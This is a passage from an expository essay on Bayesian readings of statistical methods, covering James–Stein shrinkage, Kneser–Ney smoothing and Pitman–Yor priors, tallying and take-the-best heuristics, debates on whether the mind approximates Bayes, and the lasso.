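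Frequentists can also reply that they never needed an actual prior, since Stein's guarantee holds for any fixed set of means. Their version of the prior is the list of true means. If we apply the same rule to each measurement separately, its total risk is p times its expected loss when we pick one of the p true means at random and measure it. The best such rule is therefore the Bayes rule for a prior that gives each item on the list a probability of 1/p. This prior describes the collection and doesn't assume that chance produced the means. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) recounts a similar view from Stephen Stigler, who saw Stein's method as a regression of the true means on the measurements. The coefficients of that regression depend only on averages and variances, which we can estimate without knowing the true means.

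I think this explanation of why James–Stein works is better than saying that its users believe in a normal prior, because the batters' true averages are real quantities, just as their hits are. It also explains why the choice of collection matters. Clemente's forecast depended on which other batters Efron and Morris included.

A company that runs many experiments can avoid Lindley's objection by estimating the prior from past tests and applying it to new ones. Schultzberg and Frånberg describe such priors for online product tests, which put some probability on an effect of exactly zero and spread the rest normally around zero. In their simulations, a well-calibrated prior gave the lowest estimation error, and they recommend estimating it from at least 200 past experiments. But if the company has kept only its winning experiments, the prior will overstate how large real effects are, and adding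 more winners won't correct this.

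## Kneser–Ney smoothing of word counts

Pooling many noisy estimates also helps computers predict text. A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a sentence, and speech recognizers and translation programs use these probabilities to choose between candidate sentences. The simplest way to build a language model is to count word sequences in a large collection of text. The estimated probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" is the number of times "party on Tuesday" occurs divided by the number of times "party on" does.

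*A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) uses the phrase "party on Tuesday" to show what goes wrong when probabilities are estimated directly from word counts. Suppose "party on" occurs 20 times, once before "Stan" and never before "Tuesday". The counts then give "Stan" a probability of 5% and "Tuesday" a probability of zero, so a speech recognizer will never transcribe "party on Tuesday", however clearly someone says it. Collecting more text helps only a little. A vocabulary of 17,964 words allows 5.8 trillion three-word sequences, and 14 million words of text can contain at most one in 400,000 of them.

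Smoothing methods therefore move some probability from sequences that occur in the text to sequences that don't. A simple Bayesian method adds one to every count. The result is the posterior mean under a prior that makes every distribution over the vocabulary equally plausible, and the added counts act like the imaginary respondents in the survey example. Suppose "San" occurs ten times, and the next word is "Francisco" seven times, "Diego" twice and "Jose" once. With a vocabulary of 17,964 words, adding one lowers the probability of "Francisco" from 70% to 0.04% and gives 99.9% to words that have never followed "San". *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) describes methods of this type as performing rather poorly.

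### Subtracting a discount and counting neighbours

The most successful method of this kind came from Kneser and Ney (1995), in *Improved backing-off for M-gram language modeling*. It starts by subtracting a fixed discount, between 0 and 1, from every count above zero, as Ney and colleagues had already proposed. With a discount of 0.75, the three words after "San" get

- "Francisco": (7 − 0.75)/10 = 0.625
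- "Diego": (2 − 0.75)/10 = 0.125
- "Jose": (1 − 0.75)/10 = 0.025

which leaves 0.225. The method shares this out over the whole vocabulary according to a shorter context. Here the shorter context is no context at all, so the obvious choice is to share it in proportion to how common each word is.

Kneser and Ney's new idea was to share the leftover probability according to how many different words each word follows, rather than how often it occurs. "Francisco" may be common in a newspaper, but it almost always follows "San", so its overall frequency is a bad guide to how likely it is after a word it has never followed. Suppose "Francisco" and "Tuesday" both occur seven times, "Francisco" always after "San" and "Tuesday" after five different words, and the text contains 200 different pairs of neighbouring words. "Tuesday" then gets 5/200 = 0.025 of the leftover probability and "Francisco" gets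 1/200 = 0.005. The final estimate for "Francisco" after "San" is 0.625 + 0.225 × 0.005 = 0.626. With longer contexts, the method repeats these steps, dropping the earliest word each time.

This was an engineering rule judged by its results, but Kneser and Ney also reported "two different theoretical derivations" of it. Chen and Goodman give a derivation that involves no prior. It requires a word's smoothed probabilities, averaged over all contexts, to match how often the word actually occurs. Discounting subtracts 0.75 from the count of each observed word pair. "Tuesday" follows five different words, so it loses 3.75 in total, while "Francisco" follows only one and loses 0.75. To restore the totals, the leftover probability must give back these amounts, which are proportional to the number of different words that each word follows.

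The usual measure of a language model is its perplexity on new text, which is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the words that occurred. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 words would have a perplexity of 100. Kneser and Ney reported about 10% lower perplexity and 5% fewer word errors in speech recognition. Chen and Goodman compared all the common methods on several collections of text and found that variants of Kneser–Ney performed best.

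They also found that the ideal discount is larger for sequences that occur more often, so their improved version of Kneser–Ney smoothing uses one discount for a count of one, another for two, and a third for three or more. If 600,000 word pairs occur once, 100,000 twice, 40,000 three times and 22,000 four times, their formulas give discounts of 0.75, 1.1 and 1.35.

### A prior that did worse

Meanwhile, Bayesians had tried to build language models on explicit priors. MacKay and Peto (1995) called the existing practice of mixing long and short contexts a "kludge" and derived a similar mixture from a hierarchical model. In their model, the word probabilities after "party on" follow a Dirichlet distribution centred on the word probabilities after "on". The Dirichlet extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. This prior amounts to adding a fixed number of imaginary occurrences to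 the observed counts, spread over the vocabulary in proportion to the word probabilities after "on".

The model was coherent, but its predictions were slightly worse than those of the ad hoc method. Teh later wrote that language researchers seemed to have dismissed Bayesian methods as "theoretically nice but impractical".

The problem with the Dirichlet prior is that the probability it reserves for the shorter context doesn't depend on how many different words have followed the longer one. A prior worth 2.9 imaginary occurrences reserves 2.9/12.9 = 0.225 after every context seen ten times, which is the same as Kneser–Ney reserves after "San". But if nine different words had followed some other context in its ten occurrences, one would expect the next word to be new quite often, and Kneser–Ney would reserve 0.75 × 9/10 = 0.675.

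### A restaurant with a discount

The Pitman–Yor process, named after the probabilists Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, is a prior over distributions that has this property. The easiest way to describe it is through a seating scheme. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time, each standing for one occurrence of a word. Suppose c customers are already sitting at t tables. The next customer

- joins a table with n people at it with probability (n − d)/(c + b), or
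- opens a new table with probability (b + d × t)/(c + b),

where d is a discount between 0 and 1 and b is called the concentration. Each new table receives a word drawn at random from a base distribution G, and everyone at the table counts as an occurrence of that word. Two tables can receive the same word.

If the c(w) customers with word w are sitting at t(w) tables, the probability that the next word is w is the chance of joining one of those tables plus the chance of opening a new one that happens to receive w:

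(c(w) − d × t(w))/(c + b) + (b + d × t)/(c + b) × G(w).

This rule for predicting the next word comes from a prior because the order in which customers arrive doesn't affect the probability of a seating arrangement. For example, with d = 0.5 and b = 1, the probability that the first two customers share a table and the third sits alone is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The probability that the first and third share a table and the second sits alone is 0.75 × 1/6, which is also 0.125. By de Finetti's theorem, some prior over word distributions therefore gives exactly these predictions. With d = 0, it is the Dirichlet prior.

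Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson noticed in *Interpolating Between Types and Tokens by Estimating Power-Law Generators* (2006) that the predictions closely resemble those of Kneser–Ney. Yee Whye Teh independently found the same correspondence and worked it out in full in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney* (2006). In Teh's model, every context has its own restaurant, whose base distribution is the restaurant for the same context without its earliest word. Whenever a customer opens a table in the "San" restaurant, a new customer goes to the no-context restaurant to get a word for that table. The no-context restaurant therefore receives one customer per table, however many customers sit there.

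Suppose b is zero and each restaurant has only one table per word. After "San" there are ten customers at three tables, with seven at the "Francisco" table. With d = 0.75, the formula gives "Francisco" a probability of (7 − 0.75)/10 = 0.625, plus 0.225 (0.75 × 3/10) times its base probability. The parent restaurant has received one "Francisco" for each different word that comes before it. Kneser–Ney smoothing also uses this count for its base probability, so the two formulas are the same.

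### How good the match is

The one-table rule is an approximation, because under the prior the number of tables is unknown and a Bayesian would average over all the possibilities. This hardly matters for "Francisco", because if six occurrences share a table, the chance that the seventh has its own is about 0.2%. It matters much more for common words. Suppose "the" follows "in" 200 times, its base probability is 5%, and the "in" restaurant has 1,000 tables. If the other 199 occurrences share a table, the last one has a 16% chance of having its own. Goldwater and colleagues obtained one table per word by letting d approach zero, but that would also remove the discount.

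Kneser–Ney itself is not exactly Bayesian. If words are independent draws from one unknown distribution, every prior gives the same probability to a sequence and any reordering of it. Kneser–Ney does not, so no prior can reproduce it. For example, suppose a language has two words, "yes" and "no", each with a base probability of one half, and each word is predicted from the ones before it with a discount of 0.75. Then "yes yes no" has a probability of 5.9% and "yes no yes" has a probability of 9.4%. When both base probabilities are 0.005, which is closer to a real vocabulary, "yes no yes" is only 1.5% more likely than "yes yes no".

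### What the prior assumes about language

Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. The Pitman–Yor process produces this pattern when d is above zero. Under a Dirichlet prior with b = 10 and an unlimited vocabulary, the expected number of different words is about 70 among the first 10,000 and 116 among the first million. Under a Pitman–Yor prior with the same b and d = 0.5, the expected numbers are about 620 and 6,400. New words keep appearing in real text, so an analyst with the Dirichlet prior will be too sure that the next word is one already seen.

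The hierarchy adds the assumptions that contexts ending in the same words behave alike and that the earliest word in a context matters least. Both are roughly true of English, although there are exceptions, such as a verb at the start of a long clause.

The prior also implies that discounts should grow with the count, because a word that occurs more often tends to occupy more tables. The expected number of tables grows roughly as the count raised to the power d. Chen and Goodman had already found in their data that larger counts need larger discounts, but the model explains this with one parameter, while modified Kneser–Ney needs three.

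Teh varied the parameters on a million words of newspaper text to check which parts of the prior matter. Changing b made almost no difference. Setting the discount for one-word contexts to zero, which turns the model into MacKay and Peto's, made the predictions much worse. So the model's success depends mainly on the prior's power law, which the Dirichlet distribution lacks.

### The comparison

If Kneser–Ney works because it approximates this model, doing the calculation more accurately should improve the predictions. Teh tested this in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes*, using 14 million words of Associated Press news and a sampling algorithm that averages over seating arrangements. The table gives perplexities on a separate million words.

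| Method | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | Four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser–Ney | 169.9 | 116.7 | 106.1 |
| Modified Kneser–Ney | 169.2 | 113.6 | 102.4 |
| Pitman–Yor model | 169.6 | 114.3 | 103.8 |
| Pitman–Yor model, tuned settings | 169.3 | 113.2 | 101.9 |
| Dirichlet model | 180.6 | 140.5 | 136.6 |

The Pitman–Yor model predicted better than plain Kneser–Ney in every comparison, including those with less training text, but by only about 2% for three-word sequences. The Dirichlet model did much worse, and the gap widened with longer contexts, where the counts are smaller and the prior matters more.

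But the full Bayesian calculation did slightly worse than modified Kneser–Ney. Modified Kneser–Ney is not an approximation to the model, because with one table per word the model allows only a single discount below one. Teh's explanation for the result was that the model does not describe language perfectly, so its most probable settings are not the ones that predict best. The discounts in the Kneser–Ney methods were tuned on held-out text. When Teh tuned the Pitman–Yor model's settings in a similar way, it narrowly beat modified Kneser–Ney on longer sequences and larger collections.

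The better calculation also took longer, about an hour and a half compared with ten minutes. The comparison may also depend on the text. The slides *Introduction to Hierarchical Pitman-Yor Processes* report a perplexity of 130.9 for the Pitman–Yor model and 135.9 for modified Kneser–Ney in a small test on Jane Austen's novels.

### What people built from it

An n-gram model has to fix the length of its contexts in advance, but a hierarchy of priors can include contexts of any length. Wood, Archambeau and colleagues (2009), in *A stochastic memoizer for sequence data*, extended the hierarchy back to the beginning of the text, creating a model called the sequence memoizer. They summed out most of the restaurants mathematically, so the time and memory the model needs grow only in proportion to the length of the text. Gasthaus, Wood and Teh (2010), in *Lossless compression based on the Sequence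 Memoizer*, used it to compress text, since a program that predicts the next symbol well can store it in fewer bits.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (Botha, 2014) changed the base distribution of Teh's model to handle German compounds such as "Regenschirmhersteller" (umbrella manufacturer). The extended model predicts the last part of the compound, "Hersteller", from the sentence so far, and a separate model generates the parts before it. It is hard to see how to add this to Kneser–Ney when the method is described as a list of counts and discounts, but easy when it is described as a probability model with replaceable parts.

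These methods led the field for a fairly short time. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of how language models divide up text, notes that neural networks were already strong competitors when the sequence memoizer appeared, and neural networks have since replaced count-based models in practice.

### Explanation or hindsight?

Teh chose the prior when researchers already knew which smoothing method was best, and after a more familiar prior had failed. The prior behind AIC is similar in this respect.

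But the Pitman–Yor reading is better supported, because it passed a test that an earlier interpretation failed. In 2004 Goodman interpreted a version of Kneser–Ney as an approximation to a maximum-entropy model, which makes the word probabilities as even as certain constraints allow, with an exponential prior on its parameters. As Teh points out, that model predicts worse than the method that supposedly approximates it, so the approximation can't be the reason the method works. In the Pitman–Yor case, the more exact calculation predicted better than Kneser–Ney. The power law also has support from outside smoothing, since linguists had known about it for decades.

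Other explanations of Kneser–Ney don't need this prior. *Scalable Text Mining with Sparse Generative Models* (Puurula, 2016) derives it from a model that switches between two hidden states. *Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles* (Parikh, Saluja and colleagues, 2013) treats the counts as a matrix and raises each entry to a power. A power of one keeps the ordinary counts, while a power of zero turns every nonzero count into one, so that adding them up gives the number of different neighbours. With powers in between and simplified versions of the matrices, the method also beats modified Kneser–Ney. So the Bayesian reading was not the only productive way to generalize Kneser–Ney.

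The bookkeeping argument explains the neighbour counts for any discount, without assuming anything about language. But only the prior explains why subtracting a constant should work better than adding a constant. Modified Kneser–Ney violates the bookkeeping constraint and predicts better anyway, which suggests that the shape of the discounts matters more than exact totals.

The Bayesian reading of Kneser–Ney is a good one, but the history is awkward for the universal claim. In 1995, Kneser–Ney was an incoherent rule that performed better than a coherent Bayesian language model, so choosing the model with the explicit prior would have produced a worse speech recognizer. Teh's results suggest that Kneser–Ney was closer to the right Bayesian calculation all along, but, as with the missing genotypes, nobody could have known that beforehand.

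## Rules of thumb in human judgement

Kneser–Ney smoothing was a crude rule that predicted better than a more principled model. Psychologists have found much cruder rules that can do the same.

Suppose you have to guess which of two houses sold for more, and you know which has more living space, which has more bedrooms and which has the larger garage. Each of these facts is a cue. A rule called tallying picks the house that more cues favour. Another rule, take-the-best, ranks the cues by validity, which is how often a cue favoured the right house among past pairs that differed on it, and picks the house favoured by the most valid cue on which the two differ. Suppose the validities are 80% for living space, 70% for bedrooms and 60% for the garage. If the first house has more living space but the second has more bedrooms and a larger garage, take-the-best picks the first house and tallying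 picks the second.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues study both rules as models of human judgement and have compared them with linear regression. Regression estimates a weight for every cue and allows for overlap between cues, such as larger houses tending to have more bedrooms. Both rules ignore this overlap, and tallying also ignores differences in validity. With small samples, the rules still often predicted new pairs better than regression did.

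Gigerenzer attributes this to the rules' lower variance. A regression on ten cues estimates ten weights, and in a small sample each picks up noise. Take-the-best needs only a ranking of the cues, and tallying needs only their directions, so their answers vary less from sample to sample. The rules are biased, but with little data the reduction in variance matters more than the bias. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton concluded in 2009 that "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if thinking took no time or effort.

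Hoerl and Kennard explained ridge regression in the same way, and their explanation also shows why some simplification can help but not how much.

### From regression to tallying

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) shows that each rule lies at one end of a family of Bayesian regressions that differ only in how strong the prior is. A cue counts as +1 if it favours the option on the left, −1 if it favours the one on the right, and 0 if the two are equal. The regression adds up the weighted cues and picks the left option if the sum is positive.

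The half-ridge model is the family that leads to tallying. It starts from the normal prior behind ridge regression, centred on zero with standard deviation η, and cuts off the half with the wrong sign. Someone with this prior is sure that extra living space never lowers a home's price, but is unsure how much it raises the price.

Suppose two cues each differ in ten pairs, with no pairs in common. One cue was right eight times and the other six. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.2. With a noise variance of 1, which Parpart and colleagues also used, the half-ridge model gives these posterior means.

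| Prior standard deviation η | Cue right 8 times | Cue right 6 times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.62 | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0082 | 0.0080 | 1.02 |

As the prior gets stronger, both weights shrink towards zero and their ratio approaches one. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which option scores higher, so only the ratio matters. In the limit all cues have equal weights, and adding them up is tallying.

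This result depends on the cut-off. Without it, the two weights would stay in the ratio 3 to 1 however strong the prior. When η is small, the cut-off alone gives each weight a mean of about 0.80η, whereas the data can move it only by an amount proportional to η², so a cue's known direction affects its weight far more than the data on its strength do.

Taken literally, the prior means that every cue is almost worthless, which nobody who uses cues believes. But a more reasonable prior also leads to tallying. Someone who is certain that all the cues matter equally, but doesn't know how much, should count them, whatever the data show.

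### From regression to take-the-best

Take-the-best needs a more unusual construction, which Parpart and colleagues call covariance orthogonalizing regularization (COR). They make one copy of the outcome for each cue, and each copy has its own weight on every cue. In the copy for living space, the weight on living space has a flat prior, while every other weight has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation η.

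If η is infinite, every prior is flat and every copy gives the ordinary regression answer. As η approaches zero, the weights on the other cues vanish, and each copy becomes a regression on a single cue. If the cue was right on R pairs and wrong on W, its weight is then

(R − W) / (R + W) = 2 × validity − 1.

Suppose two cues each distinguish the options in the same ten pairs, and they agree on seven of them. The first cue is right on eight pairs and the second on seven. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.19, because the weaker cue mostly repeats the information in the stronger one. With η² = 0.1, the cues' weights for their own copies of the outcome are 0.57 and 0.30. With an infinitely strong prior, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the overlap between the cues no longer affects them.

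Each copy then makes a prediction, and the final choice follows the copy whose prediction is furthest from zero. Under the infinitely strong prior, that is the copy for the most valid cue on which the options differ, so the choice matches that of take-the-best. Following the majority of the copies instead gives a version of tallying that learns the direction of each cue from the data.

This match is weaker than the one for tallying. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that COR is misspecified, because there is only one outcome, not one per cue. The prior explains only why take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues. Deciding by a single cue comes from the decision rule, which the researchers chose to reproduce take-the-best.

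### Twenty data sets

Parpart and colleagues tested both families on 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group had used to argue for simple rules. The tasks included predicting house prices, how long mammals sleep and how attractive people find certain celebrities. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 18 cues, and the researchers split each continuous cue at its median. They fitted the models to 10, 20 or 115 pairs of objects and tested them on the remaining pairs, repeating this 1,000 times for each of 21 prior strengths.

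With 10 or 20 training pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it in 18. But in the half-ridge model, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either extreme in all 20 data sets and at every training size. The paper reports the same overall pattern for COR, although its appendix says that with the take-the-best decision rule, performance "usually" peaked at an intermediate strength.

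When the regression was also given the direction of each cue, as in the half-ridge model, it beat tallying at every training size. Much of tallying's advantage therefore seems to come from regression getting the signs of some weights wrong, the problem that led Hoerl and Kennard to ridge regression. Ordinary regression is also a weak baseline with so little data, because with 18 cues and ten pairs, least squares doesn't determine a unique set of weights.

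The advantage also disappears with larger samples. In the house price data, which had 22 houses and ten cues, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training pairs and worse after 100.

These results show that each data set has a good prior strength, but not that someone with ten pairs could find it. Parpart and colleagues compared prior strengths by their accuracy on the test pairs, which a forecaster can't do in advance. But the best strength was roughly the same for every training size, as we would expect if the prior describes the environment and not the sample. Someone who had met many similar problems could therefore learn it.

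The Bayesian reading was useful here because it led to models that lie between two existing methods and can outperform both. Gigerenzer's explanation by variance doesn't rule out such models, but it is less help in building them.

### Is it ever best to ignore a cue?

Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is never optimal. This is right if the prior is correct and the information takes no time or effort to gather and use, because a Bayesian can always give a useless cue a weight of zero. If it does take time or effort, it is better to ignore a useless cue.

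In the first example, suppose each house is equally likely beforehand to have sold for more, and the three cues err independently. A cue with 80% validity multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The cues with validities of 70% and 60% multiply them by 2.33 and 1.5, or 3.5 together. Even when both contradict the best cue, the odds still favour the house it picks by 4 to 3.5. A Bayesian who knows that the houses differ in living space can therefore ignore the other two cues, as take-the-best does.

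If the garage cue had a validity of 65%, it and the other remaining cue would together multiply the odds by 4.33, enough to outweigh living space. Checking both would raise the accuracy from 80% to 80.7%. If a wrong guess costs $100, it is worth paying up to 70 cents to look them up.

Take-the-best can be the Bayes rule for an ordinary prior if the loss includes the effort of looking up cues. This explanation competes with the one that assumes an infinitely strong prior, and which fits better depends on the task. A shopper who has to visit two houses to count the bedrooms spends a lot of time on each cue, while a computer with the data already loaded spends almost none. The effort explanation doesn't work for tallying, which looks up every cue.

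Take-the-best also needs less computation than regression. With ten cues, a regression has to keep track of 45 overlaps between pairs of cues, whereas take-the-best needs only ten validities. Parpart and colleagues accept that the intermediate models may be too hard for people to compute, in which case the rules would be approximations that take less computation. But they also suggest that people may instead use an intermediate strategy and only appear to follow the rules. Their data sets can't show which is true, because they contain no human judgements about the pairs being compared.

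*Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025) derives the best way to update beliefs when computation is limited, and finds that it gives new evidence less weight than Bayes' theorem does. People have shown the same tendency in experiments. One simple rule of this type raises the likelihood to a power below one. With a power of one half, the foreman who saw one faulty part would put the probability that his machine is worn at 38% instead of 60%.

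### The argument from success

Many cognitive scientists claim more broadly that the mind as a whole approximates Bayesian inference. Their main argument is that Bayesian models predict behaviour well in many tasks, which would be surprising if the mind did nothing like Bayesian inference. Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* cites perception, motor control and navigation as areas where mental processes conform, at least approximately, to Bayesian norms.

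Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) found that people combine sight and touch nearly optimally, giving more weight to the more reliable sense. If the errors of sight have a variance of 1 and those of touch a variance of 4, the best estimate gives sight 80% of the weight. Ernst and Banks used no prior, but Zednik and Jäkel (2016) point out in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* that the same estimate has a Bayesian justification under an improper prior.

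Zednik and Jäkel also explain why such a match is weak evidence about what happens in the mind. In their example, people sort bars of different lengths into two equally common categories. The lengths average 10 centimetres in one category and 12 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. For a bar of x centimetres, the odds that it belongs to the longer category are e^(2(x − 11)), so the ideal Bayesian says "long" whenever x is above 11. Someone with no notion of probability who has learned to compare each bar with an 11-centimetre mark gives the same answers.

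A mismatch doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a person says "long" only above 11.5 centimetres. This is ideal behaviour for someone who thinks that 73% of the bars are short, or for someone who thinks the categories are equally common but finds it 2.7 times as bad to call a short bar long as to call a long bar short. The button for "short" might also be easier to reach. The modeller can also suppose that the person sees length imprecisely, or is adapted to a world outside the laboratory where short things are more common. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis have called Bayesian models of this kind "just-so stories" because adjustments like these can accommodate almost any result.

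The argument from success therefore needs evidence that Bayesian models do better than their rivals, not just that they fit. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann argue in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (2018) that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives, so its success doesn't justify believing that the mind is Bayesian.

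### What it means for a mind to approximate

Few Bayesian cognitive scientists think that people carry out the exact Bayesian calculation. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (Levy, 2023) asks what it means to claim that people reason in a Bayesian way if they only approximate that calculation.

His main example is a model by Peter Battaglia and colleagues of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In the model, a person guesses the positions and weights of the blocks and runs a rough mental simulation of what happens next. A full Bayesian would average over many simulations, but Battaglia and colleagues suppose that people run "only one or a few". They estimated that people's answers were consistent with three to seven simulations.

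Levy thinks people normally use the word "approximation" when someone deliberately solves a problem in an easier way, when the method comes very close to the right answer, or both. Both are true of a physicist who runs a million simulations because the equations are too hard to solve. But people don't decide to save effort when they look at a tower, and Levy argues that a handful of simulations doesn't come close to the right answer.

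Suppose the tower has a 70% chance of falling, given what a person can see. Someone who works this out and says "it will fall" is right 70% of the time. Someone who reports the result of one simulation is right 58% of the time, and going with the majority of five simulations raises this to 63%. A few simulations therefore do fairly well for a yes-or-no answer. They give poor estimates of the probability, since a single simulation can only give 0 or 100%. Levy's objection is therefore strong against the claim that people have nearly correct degrees of belief, but weaker against the claim that they make nearly the best choices.

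There is also evidence that people's degrees of belief are inconsistent. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people sometimes judge a combined event, such as a tower falling with its red blocks ending up nearer than its blue blocks, to be more probable than the fall alone. This is the conjunction fallacy, which no coherent set of probabilities allows. People who use only a few simulations can commit it by chance. Suppose the tower has a 70% chance of falling and the combined event has a 60% chance. A person who estimates each from a separate set of five simulations will give the combined event the higher estimate about a quarter of the time and the lower one about half the time, so a consistent bias needs another explanation. Defenders of the simulation model suggested that people sometimes simulate only part of the scene.

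In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) suspects that the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian inference rests on a mistake. Modellers borrow an algorithm that statisticians use to approximate Bayesian inference, find that it describes people well, and conclude that the mind is approximating Bayesian inference too. In Levy's view this doesn't follow, because the mind "simply works as it does". He considers three ways to interpret the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with all of them. He argues that these problems undermine one of the main reasons for the Bayesian approach, as well as its practice of starting from the ideal calculation and working down to the mental process.

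A common reply is that people are rational given their limited time and brainpower. Levy answers that this changes the subject, because people can spend their mental effort wisely without holding beliefs that fit the evidence. A scientist weighing evidence should still aim for beliefs that fit it.

### When approximating is as hard as the exact calculation

Approximation is also supposed to explain how a brain could do Bayesian inference, since the exact calculation is often far too long. The number of possible explanations doubles with each hypothesis that can be true or false, so 30 such hypotheses have more than a billion combinations. Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

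Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, point out that accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem tractable in general. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is above some fixed level, however low. Approximate methods that run fast in practice are fast because the cases people try them on have some special structure.

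This result counts against a simple version of the universal claim. If closely approximating the exact Bayesian calculation is as hard as doing it, then no fast method can approximate it everywhere unless all NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. The result doesn't favour non-Bayesian methods, however, because no method of any kind can quickly find a nearly best explanation in every case. Take-the-best is fast because it isn't designed to find one in every case.

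Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, add that "approximate" has at least three meanings. An answer may be almost as probable as the best one, it may resemble the best one, or it may have a high chance of being the best one. An answer can be a good approximation in one of these senses and a poor one in the others. For example, a doctor's diagnosis may get nine of ten details right and still be very improbable because of the tenth.

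They want anyone who claims that people approximate Bayes to say what they mean by "approximate" and, if the approximation is hard in general, which features of everyday problems make it easier. They also ask for a proof that these features are enough and evidence that everyday problems have them.

In one case, the task is to find the explanation that is best under the largest number of possible background conditions. The method picks background conditions at random, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. The number of steps for one vote grows in proportion to c^w × n, where n is the number of variables, c is the number of values each can take, and w is the treewidth, which is low when the variables form clusters with few links between them. For 100 true-or-false variables, one vote takes about 3,200 steps if w is 5, and 110 trillion if w is 40.

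The number of votes needed depends on how much the background matters. If 90% of background conditions favour the same explanation, five votes identify it with 99% probability. If there are two explanations and only 51% of conditions favour one of them, reaching the same probability takes about 13,500 votes, and the majority can be far narrower when there are many background variables. The method is therefore fast only if links are mostly local and the background seldom matters. Even then, finding the answer with certainty remains intractable, so approximating helps.

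There is little evidence that everyday problems have these features. Kwisthout and van Rooij know of no study that directly confirms that background conditions rarely matter in human reasoning. They argue that networks with low treewidth are less prone to overfitting, and that people seem to avoid it.

### Learning from people's mistakes

Defenders of sampling models think human errors are evidence that the mind approximates probabilistic inference. Sanborn (2015) explains in *Types of approximation for probabilistic cognition* that a sampling algorithm gives the right answer with unlimited samples but can be biased with few, and that each algorithm has its own biases.

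One such algorithm is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from an initial guess and moves in small random steps. If each step on average removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the right answer, 35% of the distance is left after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. Someone who stops early will give an answer too close to the starting point. People show this bias, called anchoring, even when they know their starting point is wrong.

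Another algorithm, the particle filter, keeps a small set of hypotheses and discards those that fit new data badly. In simple versions, a discarded hypothesis can't come back, so early evidence counts for more than late evidence. Sanborn reports that this explains why the order of evidence matters in category learning, causal learning and sentence comprehension. Variational methods replace the true posterior with the nearest distribution of a simpler kind. They give the same answer every time and stay biased however long they run, so they are better suited to explaining stable errors, while sampling is better suited to explaining answers that vary.

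The claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference can be tested only if researchers commit in advance to a particular algorithm, because a particular algorithm predicts particular errors. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief-Updating?*, defends Bayesian accounts against Eric Mandelbaum, who had argued that people sometimes change their beliefs in ways that are perverse by Bayesian standards. Haydar replies that such behaviour can result from a Bayesian system with limited resources. That may be so, but if any departure from Bayes' theorem can be attributed to limited resources, the claim that the mind approximates Bayes is no easier to test.

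Zednik and Jäkel think much of this dispute is unnecessary, because Bayesian modelling is best understood as a way of finding hypotheses. A researcher works out the ideal answer to a task, adjusts it to fit what people do, and then looks for an algorithm that could produce that behaviour, often by borrowing one from statistics or machine learning. Whether people are rational is then a "red herring", because the ideal answer is a starting point and the research may well end with a process that is not ideal.

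Their best example is a 2010 study in which Sanborn and colleagues took an existing Bayesian model of how people learn categories and compared three algorithms that approximate it. The order in which people saw the examples affected their judgements in a way that favoured one of the three, the particle filter. The model's exact calculation couldn't have predicted this effect, because its result doesn't depend on the order.

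Seen this way, Bayesian cognitive science relies on the usefulness claim, not the universal one. Zednik and Jäkel don't promise that the strategy will succeed. The hypotheses it suggests depend on which algorithms statisticians happen to have invented and which adjustments a researcher prefers, so two researchers who start from the same behaviour may reach conflicting accounts of it. Researchers then have to test those accounts experimentally, as they would hypotheses from any other source.

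## The lasso

Take-the-best ignores most cues by design. Statisticians have a regression method that also drops predictors, but it picks out the ones to drop from the data. Robert Tibshirani introduced it in 1996 and called it the lasso, for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". It chooses the coefficients that minimise

½ Σ(y − prediction)² + λ Σ|β|,

where λ is a penalty weight that the analyst sets. Ridge regression adds up the squares of the coefficients in its penalty, while the lasso adds up their absolute sizes.

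In the simplest case there is one measurement y of one unknown β, and the lasso minimises ½(y − β)² + λ|β|. For positive β, the slope of this expression is β − y + λ, which is zero at β = y − λ. If y is positive but smaller than λ, the expression increases as β rises from zero, so the lasso estimate is exactly zero. The same argument applies to negative measurements with the signs reversed. The lasso therefore moves every measurement towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 1, a measurement of 3 becomes 2, −1.4 becomes −0.4, and 0.6 becomes 0. Ridge regression with k = 1 would halve all three and set none of them to zero.

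### The Laplace reading

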